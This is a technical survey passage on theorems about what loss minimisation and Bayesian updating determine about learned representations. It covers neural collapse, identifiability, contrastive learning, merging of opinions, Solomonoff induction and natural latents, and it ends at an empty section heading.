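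## Theorems on what minimising a loss determines

Some theorems describe what all the global minimisers of a loss have in common, regardless of the path training takes. Any optimiser that reaches a global minimum will find a solution with these shared properties. Where the minimisers differ, the optimiser and the network's design determine which one is learned. Most of these theorems assume unlimited data and a network flexible enough to compute any function.

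### What a perfect predictor has to know

Let a model predict f(x) for an uncertain numerical outcome y. For a given input x, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(y − f(x))²] = Var(y | x) + (f(x) − E[y | x])²

The model cannot affect the first part of the loss, so the minimiser predicts the conditional mean, E[y | x]. It needs no other information about the outcome.

Cross-entropy is the expected value of −log q(y | x), where q(y | x) is the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. It also splits in two:

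E[−log q(y | x)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the true distribution p(y | x), which the model cannot change. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if q equals p. A perfect minimiser of cross-entropy must therefore reproduce the whole conditional distribution.

Suppose that the outcome after input A is 0 or 10 with equal chance, and the outcome after input B is 4 or 6 with equal chance. Both means are 5, so a perfect minimiser of squared error can give A and B the same representation. Under cross-entropy, merging them raises the loss. If A and B are equally common, a model that merges them can at best give each of the four outcomes a probability of 1/4, for a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. A model that separates them can reach log 2, or about 0.69. For a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 or 0, minimising either loss requires the same distinctions between inputs,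 because the mean is the probability of a yes.

These results set a minimum for what a representation must contain. They do not imply that a network discards anything, since it could carry the entire input to its last layer and ignore most of it there. Proving that training discards information requires a further assumption, such as a limit on the length of the representation vectors.

### Neural collapse

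Suppose that every input belongs with certainty to one of K equally common classes. All inputs in a class then have the same ideal output. In *neural collapse*, they also have the same representation, and the K class points are arranged symmetrically. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning*, prove that this arrangement is optimal for a supervised loss that they derive from InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss. (The corresponding loss for the spectral contrastive loss has a different optimum.)

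A similar argument works for ordinary cross-entropy. If the last layer's weights are fixed, the loss for inputs of one class is a convex function of the representation. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each representation with the class average therefore never raises the average loss, and lowers it if the original representations led to different predictions. So at the minimum, no variation within a class affects the output.

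With their length limited, the class points can reduce the loss further only by moving apart. For K vectors of length 1,

0 ≤ ‖v₁ + … + v_K‖² = K + Σᵢ≠ⱼ vᵢ·vⱼ

so the average cosine between two different vectors cannot be lower than −1/(K − 1). In the most spread-out arrangement, every pair has exactly this cosine. Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a tetrahedron. The general name is a *simplex equiangular tight frame*.

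If the classes are dogs, wolves and cars, a collapsed network represents all dogs by one point, which contains no information about breed, posture or size. It also places dogs exactly as far from wolves as from cars. This is an extreme abstraction that keeps the label and drops variation within classes and similarities between them. Collapse is a property of the minimum, however, and if training stops earlier, the network may still have plenty of variation within its classes.

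### Why unlabelled data cannot single out the factors

A more ambitious goal is to recover the hidden factors that produced the data, such as the size and brightness of an object in a picture. The factors are *identifiable* if every minimiser of the loss recovers the same ones, up to a stated class of changes such as rotations. A representation is *disentangled* if changing one factor changes only one of its coordinates.

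Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled data alone. To see why, let size z₁ and brightness z₂ be independent, each with a standard normal distribution, and define

ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These two mixtures are also independent and standard normal. We can therefore imagine a second world in which ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are the true factors, and the process that produces images first converts them back into z₁ and z₂. Both worlds produce the same distribution of images, so a method that uses only images must return the same representation in both. If each coordinate of that representation depends on only one of the original factors, it depends on both of the new ones, so the representation is entangled in at least one of the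 worlds.

The theorem covers any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. If the factors are not normally distributed, one can convert each to a normal variable by matching percentiles, rotate the normal variables, and convert them back.

By a related argument, Wentworth's conditional independence may determine what information a summary contains, but it cannot determine the coordinates that express it. If distant parts of the world are independent given z, they are also independent given ẑ, because z and ẑ can be computed from each other.

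In the same 2018 paper, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a few noisy numbers and then reconstruct it, to see how much the loss matters in practice. They compared six losses, each with a different penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. They used six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven sets of simple images, and kept the architecture and optimiser the same. On average, the choice of loss explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Loss and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. When the researchers chose settings on one dataset and measure and tried them on another, the result matched or beat a randomly chosen model only 54.9% of the time.

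The theorem concerns arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the structure of real data may lead some models to learn the true factors. A learner can also avoid the theorem's limits if it has labels or information about which inputs belong together, and the positive results since then rely on one or the other.

### Models with equal outputs

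Two models might agree with each other whether or not either has found the true factors. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that give an output y the probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Here f(x) is the representation just before the output layer, with M coordinates, and g(y) is a learned vector for each label or next word. Most classifiers and language models have this form.

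Suppose that a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities on every input. The ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs a and b is then also the same in both models. Taking the ratio cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

(g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x)

Every pair of outputs gives one such linear equation. If M pairs have linearly independent difference vectors in both models, the equations give f′(x) = A f(x), where A is an invertible matrix that does not depend on x. A is a gauge, so the outputs determine the last representation up to a gauge.

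The condition requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. A language model with a few thousand coordinates and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens has enough. An image classifier with 10 classes and 512 coordinates has too few, so its difference vectors span at most nine directions, and two models with identical outputs can differ arbitrarily in the other 503. The theorem applies only to the layer directly before the output.

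Because A can stretch some directions more than others, mKNN and CKA are poor tests of the theorem. Roeder and colleagues instead used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two representations that correlate best. In their 2020 experiments on patches of CIFAR-10 images, this similarity rose during training and was higher with more data and wider networks. They also compared four sizes of the language model GPT-2 and found that the last layers were more alike than any of the three earlier layers they tested. This fits the theorem, although the theorem does not strictly apply to these models because they differ in width and in their predictions.

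Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, extended this kind of argument to the true factors. They assume each input comes from a hidden point z on a unit sphere, and class c produces points with a density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). This *von Mises–Fisher distribution* is a bell-shaped cloud centred on v_c, and κ controls how tight it is. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds between classes c and d at z as κ(v_c − v_d)·z, which a perfect minimiser of cross-entropy must match. If there are enough classes and they are sufficiently spread out, the resulting linear equations make the representation a linear function of z.

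This result is compatible with neural collapse, even though both describe global minimisers of cross-entropy, because they make different assumptions about the labels. In Reizinger and colleagues' model the clouds overlap, so any point could belong to any class, and the network has to encode z to get the class probabilities right. Neural collapse assumes that every label is certain, so there are no such probabilities to estimate. An ordinary image dataset, with one label per picture, seems closer to the assumption behind neural collapse. Yet Reizinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that linear readouts could recover proxies for the hidden factors from networks trained on ImageNet, which suggests that real classifiers do not collapse completely.

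### Nearly equal outputs

Separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs, and nearly equal outputs guarantee much less than identical ones would. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) gives a proof in which, as a parameter ρ grows, the probability of the most likely label approaches 1 in both models and terms of the KL divergence between the models go to zero.

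A toy example shows how different the representations can be in such a case. Two models each represent six classes as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, with class vectors of length 20 in the same directions. Going round the circle, the order is cat, dog, wolf, car, lorry, bus in the first model and cat, lorry, dog, bus, wolf, car in the second. Both models give the correct class a probability of about 0.9999 on every input. But no linear map turns one arrangement into the other, because a linear map from a regular hexagon to itself keeps neighbouring corners next to each other, and the cat has different neighbours in the two models.

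The models do disagree about the tiny probabilities of the wrong answers. For a picture of a cat, the first model gives "dog" a far higher probability than "lorry", and the second does the reverse. Roeder and colleagues' proof uses the logarithms of such ratios, so these disagreements matter to it however small the probabilities are. But cross-entropy weights each answer by its true probability, so an error about an answer that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to the loss. We would therefore expect low loss to constrain representations more tightly when many answers are plausible, as with the next word of a sentence, than when one answer is nearly certain.

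### What InfoNCE determines

InfoNCE does not need labels, but it does need pairs of related inputs. Each training example consists of an *anchor*, a related input called the *positive*, such as another crop of the same photograph, and M unrelated *negatives*. Let the hidden factors of an input be a point z on a unit sphere. A fixed process turns z into an input, and the network turns the input into another point on a unit sphere, h(z). If z̃ is the positive and z₁ to z_M are the negatives, the loss is

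L = E[−log( e^(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ) / (e^(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ) + Σᵢ e^(h(z)·h(zᵢ)/τ)) )]

The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. As M grows, the denominator approaches M times the average of e^(h(z)·h(z′)/τ) over all points z′. Subtracting log M, which does not depend on the network, gives the limit

L − log M → E[−h(z)·h(z̃)/τ] + E[log avg e^(h(z)·h(z′)/τ)]

Up to another constant, this is a cross-entropy. The true distribution is p(z̃ | z), the law by which positives are sampled, and the model's distribution is

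q(z̃ | z) = e^(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ) / ∫ e^(h(z)·h(z′)/τ) dz′

*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) used this limit to prove that InfoNCE can recover the hidden factors. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, give a proof that does not require h to be differentiable. The main assumptions are that z is uniform on the sphere and that positives follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around the anchor, with density proportional to e^(κ z·z̃).

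The cross-entropy is lowest when q equals p. This match is possible only if τ = 1/κ, and it then means that

h(z)·h(z̃) = z·z̃ + c(z)

for some c(z) that does not depend on z̃. The density of positives is above zero everywhere, so the equation holds for almost every pair of points on the sphere. As z̃ moves over the sphere, z·z̃ takes every value from −1 to 1. The left-hand side has to stay between −1 and 1 too, so c(z) must be zero. The network therefore preserves all dot products and, because ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2a·b for points on a unit sphere, all distances. Such a map is a rotation or a reflection, so every minimiser has the form h(z) = Az with an orthogonal matrix A.

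This is a stronger guarantee than linear identifiability. Two networks that reached the minimum would have mKNN and CKA scores of exactly 1. Their representations could still be entangled, because a rotation mixes the coordinates.

The proof works because positives are more frequent closer to the anchor, so distances can be inferred from their frequencies. In *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025) studied a setting without these differences in frequency, where each image has exactly one matching caption. They analysed the loss used for Google's SigLIP models, in which every image–caption pair is a separate yes-or-no question and the temperature and a bias are trainable. If, for some threshold b and margin m > 0, every matching pair has a dot product of at least b + m and every other pair has one of at most b − m, then scaling up the scores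 drives the loss to zero, however the representations are otherwise arranged. An image and its caption need not be close together. In eight SigLIP models, they found that a flat boundary perfectly separated the representations of images from those of texts. InfoNCE with a trainable temperature allows similar freedom, with a separate threshold for each image.

A low contrastive loss does guarantee good search results. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, measuring ranking quality as the probability that a model scores a relevant item above an irrelevant one. A model with loss L falls short of the best possible ranking quality by at most a constant times √(L − L*), where L* is the lowest possible loss. Unlike the recovery theorem, this bound covers models that only come near the minimum. In Maxwell's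 terms, a contrastive loss needs much weaker conditions to produce a useful abstraction than to produce a unique one.

### The diversity condition

Real positives rarely cover the whole sphere. If a training pipeline makes positives by recolouring photographs, for example, the shapes in a pair are always the same. Zaliaduonis and colleagues define the *diversity condition*, which such a pipeline violates. For almost every anchor z and every set A of points,

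if P(z̃ ∈ A | z) = 0, then P(z ∈ A) = 0

In words, any region of the hidden space that occurs in the data at all must have some chance of supplying the positive for almost any anchor. Von Mises–Fisher pairs meet the condition because their density is above zero everywhere. (Roeder and colleagues use the same name for their requirement of linearly independent difference vectors, which is a different condition.)

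Picture the hidden sphere as a globe on which an anchor and its positive always have the same latitude. Write z = (u, v), where u is the height along the axis and v is the position in the plane around it. For λ slightly below 1, the map

h_λ(u, v) = (u, λv) / ‖(u, λv)‖

pushes every point towards the nearer pole. This shrinks the circles of latitude and so brings anchors and positives closer together. At u = 0.6, with a positive a quarter of the way round the circle, λ = 0.9 raises their dot product from 0.36 to 0.41.

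The squeeze also makes the points less evenly spread, which raises the second term of the loss. But Zaliaduonis and colleagues show that this term has zero slope at λ = 1. For a tiny squeeze, closer pairs lower the loss in proportion to 1 − λ, while the increase from uneven spreading is negligible in comparison. Some distorted map therefore has a lower loss than every rotation, so the correct geometry is no longer a minimiser. Giving the network more capacity cannot solve this, because the distorted map would still have the lower loss.

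The problem arises because the model's distribution q covers the whole sphere, while the positives lie on one circle. Zaliaduonis and colleagues therefore propose a corrected loss that draws the negatives from the same circle. If τ = 1/κ, any rotation then makes q equal to p again, so the rotations are minimisers.

They are not the only ones, because the corrected loss never compares points at different latitudes. Rotating each circle of latitude around the axis by a different angle would break up the continents but leave the dot products within each circle, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Laying the circle at 30° north on top of the one at 30° south would also leave the loss unchanged, but the representation would no longer distinguish north from south at that latitude. The correction is also hard to apply to real data, where nobody knows exactly which factors the pairs hold fixed. Zaliaduonis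 and colleagues suggest using further altered copies of the anchor as negatives, but present the loss mainly as a theoretical tool.

### Experiments on diversity and architecture

Zaliaduonis and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data whose known hidden factors were points on an ordinary sphere, with τ = 0.3 and κ = 1/τ. Five processes turned the points into inputs. One left them unchanged, one mapped them linearly into seven dimensions, one twisted the sphere into a spiral, one rotated it in separate patches, and one passed the points through a fixed neural network. The encoder was either a general-purpose fully connected network or an "inverse" encoder whose design mirrored the process it had to undo. They trained each combination of process and encoder five times with Adam. To violate the diversity condition, they held the first hidden coordinate fixed within each pair.

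The scores below are R², the share of the variance in the true factors that a linear function of the learned representation explains. The last three columns show results when the diversity condition is violated.

| Process | Diversity holds, general encoder | General encoder | General encoder, corrected loss | Inverse encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
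| Linear | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Fixed network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | – |
| Patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

With full diversity, the general encoder recovered the factors almost perfectly, as the theorem predicts. Its score for matching individual coordinates one to one was only 0.78 to 0.86, as one would expect if it had learned a rotation of the factors. With one coordinate fixed, recovery mostly failed. The spiral's score of 0.72 is unreliable, because its standard deviation across runs was 0.33 and another set of runs under the same conditions averaged 0.33.

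The final losses confirm that poor optimisation did not cause the failures. On the unchanged points, the general encoder reached a loss of 5.71, compared with 6.06 for the inverse encoder that recovered the factors. A network that gave both members of each pair the same representation and still spread the inputs evenly over the sphere would have a loss of log M + log(τ sinh(1/τ)) − 1/τ, or about 5.70 if M equals the batch size of 2,000. The general encoder therefore seems to have dropped everything that varied within a pair and wound the one shared coordinate over the whole sphere, where a linear readout could not recover it.

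This reading also fits a test with ten hidden coordinates and a linear process. Fixing one coordinate cut R² from 0.97 to 0.02, but fixing nine gave 0.30. The representation had to keep more information when the pairs had more in common.

The corrected loss brought R² to between 0.60 and 0.65. A network that recovered two of the three coordinates and lost the third would score 2/3, so the network may have merged the hemispheres, though other distortions could give a similar score. The inverse encoder did much better with the ordinary loss because its design ruled out most of the low-loss distortions. Combining it with the corrected loss lowered its score to between 0.57 and 0.71. The ordinary negatives had at least required it to keep different latitudes apart.

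The inverse encoders show that architecture can supply what the pairs leave out, but most of the answer was built into them, and nobody can design such an encoder for photographs. For a more realistic test, Zaliaduonis and colleagues trained three networks of about 11 million weights each on CIFAR-10 images: a convolutional ResNet-18, a vision transformer and a fully connected network. They made positives by cropping alone, by a full set of alterations such as cropping, recolouring and blurring, or by all of them except cropping. They measured how well a linear classifier could predict an image's class from the representation.

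The full set gave the highest accuracy for every network, although cropping alone did nearly as well for the fully connected one. ResNet-18 came first and the fully connected network last in all three regimes, and the gap between them was much wider without cropping than with the full set. The ranking alone is weak evidence for the theory, because convolutional networks usually beat fully connected ones on images. The wider gap is more informative, but class accuracy does not measure recovery of hidden factors, which are unknown for CIFAR-10. Cropping might also help the fully connected network by exposing it to objects in different positions, which a convolutional network handles by design.

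## Theorems on when ideal predictors come to agree

An ideal Bayesian agent starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over everything it might observe, and revises it by Bayes' rule, which determines how each observation changes each probability. The agent has no architecture, loss function or optimiser, so its inductive bias is entirely in the prior. Wentworth's defence of the natural abstraction hypothesis relied on data outweighing such biases, and theorems give conditions under which this happens for Bayesian agents.

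### Merging of opinions

Let P and Q be two agents' distributions over infinite sequences of observations. Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. When this holds in both directions, the agents agree on which events are possible, as Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, gloss the condition. After both agents have seen the same n observations, the largest disagreement between them about any event A is

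dₙ = sup over A of |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)|

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ goes to zero with probability 1 under Q. This is a strong kind of agreement because dₙ covers even events about the infinitely distant future.

The proof in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* uses the ratio of the probabilities that Q and P assign to the data so far. Under the theorem's condition, this ratio settles at a finite positive value with probability 1 under Q. New data would keep moving the ratio if the agents still assigned different probabilities to what came next, so once it has settled, their forecasts must nearly match.

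Without the condition, agents can disagree forever. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7. Alice thinks that its bias is either 0.5 or 0.7, with equal chance, and Bob thinks that it is either 0.5 or 0.9. In the long run, Bayes' rule favours whichever bias q has the smallest relative entropy (KL divergence) from the truth:

D(0.7 ‖ q) = 0.7 ln(0.7/q) + 0.3 ln(0.3/(1 − q))

The relative entropy is 0 for q = 0.7, 0.082 for 0.5 and 0.154 for 0.9, in nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). Alice therefore converges to 0.7. Bob's two options are both wrong by 0.2, but 0.5 is closer in relative entropy, so he converges to 0.5. After 100 flips with 70 heads, Alice favours 0.7 over 0.5 by about 3,700 to 1, and Bob favours 0.5 over 0.9 by about 1,260 to 1. More flips make both more certain, but their forecasts for the next flip stay about 0.2 apart.

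The theorem does not apply because Alice gives probability 1/2 to the event that 70% of flips will be heads in the long run, while Bob gives it zero. The ratio of their probabilities for the data keeps growing, by about 8.6% per flip on average.

The condition can also hold in only one direction. Suppose Alice considers biases of 0.5 and 0.7, while Carol considers 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Carol allows for everything that Alice does, so their predictions merge if the true bias is 0.5 or 0.7. If it is 0.9, Carol converges to 0.9 and Alice to 0.7, the closest value she considers.

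*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) cites a stronger result by Nielsen and Stewart (2018). If P is not absolutely continuous with respect to Q, then P assigns positive probability to dₙ approaching 1, the largest possible disagreement, as shared evidence accumulates. For example, Alice assigns probability 1/2 to this happening between her and Bob.

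The theorem gives no fixed rate, and merging can be slow. QuantEcon simulated one agent who initially expected 11% heads and another who expected 89%, both with smooth priors over all biases between 0 and 1. Across 80 coins with biases drawn from the first agent's prior, dₙ averaged 0.49 after 500 flips and 0.30 after 2,000. It fell most slowly for coins that almost never landed heads, because the second agent had considered such coins very unlikely.

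Agents also agree with each other more easily than with the truth. A smooth prior gives probability zero to any exact bias. So if the coin's bias is exactly 0.7, both agents' forecasts of the whole infinite future stay at distance 1 from the true distribution, however many flips they see. Their forecasts for the next flip still converge to 0.7, and most predictors only need to forecast the next step.

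### Solomonoff's prior

Bob fails because he has ruled out the truth. Ray Solomonoff's prior avoids this for every environment that a computer could simulate. Take a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program, and let ℓ(p) be the length of program p in bits. The prior probability that a binary sequence begins with x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum covers the programs whose output begins with x, without counting any that merely add unnecessary bits to another such program. Short programs contribute the most, so the prior favours sequences with a simple description.

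The main premise is that the true environment μ is computable, meaning that some program can calculate its probabilities. If the shortest such program has K bits, then, up to a constant factor,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) μ(x) for every x

This property is called dominance, and *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* describes it as the central ingredient of the convergence proof. It implies that the relative entropy from μ to M is at most K ln 2, however long the sequence. That total is the sum of the expected relative entropies of the individual predictions, and each of these is at least twice the squared error in the predicted probability of a 1. Therefore

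Σₜ E[(M(1 | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − μ(1 | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))²] ≤ (K ln 2)/2

with a small addition for the constant factor. The sum runs over infinitely many predictions but stays finite, so the errors must shrink to zero. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Solomonoff's result covers any computable environment, including random ones. If K = 100, for example, the total squared error is at most about 35. The expected number of predictions that are wrong by 0.1 or more is then at most about 3,500.

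The bound depends on the choice of computer, because K does. If a program of c bits can make U imitate another universal computer V, then K on U is at most c bits larger than K on V. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) states that the prior based on U is then always at least 2^(−c) times the one based on V. With c = 1,000, the limit on the number of errors of 0.1 or more can rise by about 35,000. c has no upper limit, so for any finite amount of data some universal computer has a prior that still predicts badly.

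Neth illustrates this with a sequence that starts with ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, the shortest program that produces those zeros continues with more zeros. But one can design a universal language in which "ten zeros, then ones forever" has the shorter program, and a predictor based on that language predicts a one. Still, the priors based on the two languages are each at least a positive constant times the other, so neither rules out anything that the other allows. Neth normalises them so that their probabilities add up to 1, then uses the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to show that their predictions almost surely merge in the long run.

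No algorithm can compute Solomonoff's prior, however, and Neth argues that computable approximations to it lose the guarantee of convergence. The argument uses a construction by Hilary Putnam that builds a sequence against any given computable predictor. Whenever the predictor gives a 1 less than half the probability, the next bit is a 1, and otherwise it is a 0. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the whole sequence probability zero. Two computable approximations can give probability zero to different sequences, and then they may never merge.

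Neth objects that requiring all approximations to rule out the same sequences would build in assumptions beyond computability, which Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid. A neural network together with its training algorithm is a computable predictor, so the universal guarantee doesn't apply to it either. Whether two networks converge depends on what their inductive biases rule out.

### From shared predictions to shared concepts

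Two agents can agree on every prediction but arrive at their predictions in different ways. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives the example of Alice, who models some numbers as rolls of a biased die, and Bob, who models them with a complicated neural network. They make the same predictions, but it is not obvious that anything inside Bob's model corresponds to the die's bias.

The bias is a *latent*, a variable that an agent does not observe but uses to explain what it does observe. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) worked out when one agent's latent must be a function of another's. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observables, such as the molecular states of two separate regions of a gas. Wentworth and Lorell use two conditions on a latent Λ.

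*Mediation* means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

*Redundancy* means that each observable determines Λ by itself:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A *natural latent* is a variable that we can determine from either of two parts of a system, and the two parts are independent given its value. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two separate regions of a gas at equilibrium. We can measure it in either region, and once we know it, the motion of the molecules in one region gives almost no further information about the other.

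The central theorem is that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. Suppose Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant. Given a value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Alice's latent, so they always match. If f₁(X₁) could still be either "hot" or "cold", then f₂(X₂) would sometimes be "hot" when f₁(X₁) was "cold". Alice's latent therefore has only one possible value for each value of Bob's, so it is a function of Bob's.

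If both agents' latents are natural, the argument also works in reverse, so each agent's latent is a function of the other's. The two latents then contain the same information, though perhaps in different coordinates.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved a converse. If Alice's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, and she can compute it from any mediating latent that Bob might choose, then her latent must be natural. Bob could choose X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, and he could choose X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

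### Two batches of coin flips

Real observables rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem has an approximate version. Let ε_med be the information, in bits, that X₁ and X₂ still share given Bob's latent. Let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing only one of the observables. Then the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

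Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin, whose bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Bob's latent is the bias, and Alice's is the median of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The second batch usually has the same median as the first, unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty about the median is then at most about one bit. The exact calculation gives ε_red = 0.058 bits. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines the median to within about 0.12 bits, and a more careful version of the proof reduces this to 0.058.

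The median is redundant but does not mediate between the batches. Even if we know that most flips in both batches were heads, the coin could land heads 55% or 95% of the time, so each batch still carries information about the other. For an example of a natural latent, suppose instead that the coin comes from a bag with equal numbers of coins with biases 0.5 and 0.7. The type of coin mediates exactly, and 1,000 flips identify it with a chance of error below one in a billion. If Bob makes the same predictions, any latent of his that mediates between the batches must almost completely determine the type of coin.

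The length of the batches matters. *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier forum post, notes that two single flips of a coin with unknown bias have no good natural latent, because one flip reveals too little about the bias.

A bias that varies continuously is a harder case, even with long batches. Wentworth and Lorell expect a die's bias to be an approximate natural latent between the first 500 and the last 500 of 1,000 rolls. But no finite batch reveals the bias exactly, so redundancy requires rounding it. With coarse rounding, the batches still share information about where the bias lies within each interval, while with fine rounding, their estimates often fall in different intervals. Longer batches allow finer rounding, but the same trade-off returns at that scale. The theorem therefore suits discrete distinctions better, such as which of two coins someone is flipping. This fits Wentworth's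 earlier view that natural concepts are approximately discrete.

### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

- Alice and Bob have the same probability distribution over X₁ and X₂.
- They agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂.
- Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂.
- Alice's latent is natural, which requires that a natural latent exists for these observables.

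The theorem relates latents that the agents already have, and does not show that training with a particular loss or optimiser would produce one. Wentworth and Lorell give only an informal argument that it would. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observables, so they expect systems with limited bandwidth to use it when predicting one observable from another. It is also the largest redundant variable, so they expect systems that need to be robust to errors in individual inputs to keep track of it.

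A network without such limits can meet the third assumption without learning any abstraction. For example, a network that predicts the right half of a photograph from the left could carry every pixel of the left half through to its last layer, and those pixels mediate perfectly. If "cow" is a natural latent between the two halves, it is a function of those pixels, but this was already true before training. The function might also be very hard to compute, because the theorem places no limit on its complexity.

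This supports Maxwell's guess that rewarding conditional independence alone would not give a compact summary. Mediation sets a minimum for the information in a latent, and redundancy sets a maximum. Together they still don't limit the number of coordinates, since a network could store the same temperature in a hundred of them.

### When predictions only nearly match

The first assumption is fragile. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell gave a counterexample to their own hope that nearly equal predictions would be enough. Suppose X₁ and X₂ each consist of a million random bits, and X₂ is either an exact copy of X₁ or independent of it. Alice gives independence a probability of 2^(−50) and a copy the remaining probability, while Bob does the reverse.

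For Alice, X₁ is a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a latent that contains no information is natural to about the same accuracy. The two latents differ by a million bits, but the relative entropy between the agents' distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction. That is small for language models, since two models whose predictions differ by 0.01 bits per token reach 50 bits within 5,000 tokens. The result resembles the one for classifiers, where nearly equal outputs allowed very different representations.

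Some readers doubted that this was a flaw. One pointed out that a small amount of evidence sometimes should change an agent's concepts, as when a short report of a decisive experiment changes how a scientist divides up a whole subject. Another argued that Alice and Bob are in very different epistemic situations, and that two networks trained on slightly different data, or a network and a person, probably do not differ in this way. This is plausible, but it means relative entropy is the wrong measure of how similar two predictors are, and nobody in the discussion had a proven replacement.

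Wentworth and Lorell found a partial repair, which is to construct a latent by randomly resampling each observable given the others. In the counterexample, the agents' resampled latents still differ by about a million bits, but what each value implies about the observables differs by only about 100 bits on average. They later proved a general bound for this construction but called it mediocre because it grows with the number of observables. The 2025 paper avoids the problem by assuming that the predictions match exactly.

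### How to divide the world

In the discussion of *Natural Latents: The Math*, one reader also questioned the second assumption with an example. Someone takes a doughnut from each of three boxes every day. All three boxes have the same ratio of big to small doughnuts, but only two have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. The reader asked whether the extra correlation between those two boxes meant that the three doughnuts had no natural latent.

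Another participant suggested treating size and flavour as separate observables, so that there could be a natural latent for size across all three boxes. But the same participant pointed out that, with enough freedom to choose the observables, one could find a shared latent for almost any collection, such as car tyres, trees and philosophy papers. One reply was that physical location limits the choice, because an agent's sensors and actuators occupy particular places and the world's causal structure divides naturally into small regions of space and time. This helps with a gas or a gearbox, but it is less clear how it would help with a language model, whose observations are tokens of text.

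An exact natural latent requires that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) never differ, so any combination of observations that would make them differ must be impossible. In another exchange, a reader objected that adding a little noise would make every combination possible without changing much. The reply was that an approximate natural latent only requires those combinations to have probability near zero. For example, if one region of a gas indicates 10°C, another is very unlikely to indicate 20°C.

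A reviewer considered the post a classic but pointed out a larger gap, which is that nobody knows which kinds of agent and environment give rise to many natural latents. The reviewer hoped for a theorem showing that a learner with limited computing power will have certain parts in its model of a well-understood environment, and that these parts will remain as it gets more data.

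## Theorems on when separately trained networks learn the same representation

Networks with equal outputs can differ in the gauge of a hidden layer, so something else in training must determine it. Two groups have identified what does in models simple enough to solve exactly. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, prove that the noise and finite steps of SGD favour a single representation, which networks share even if their inputs are coded differently. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove that under gradient flow part of the representation depends on the random starting weights, and that two contrastive losses can produce representations that agree only on the order of distances.

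### Networks that receive different versions of the data

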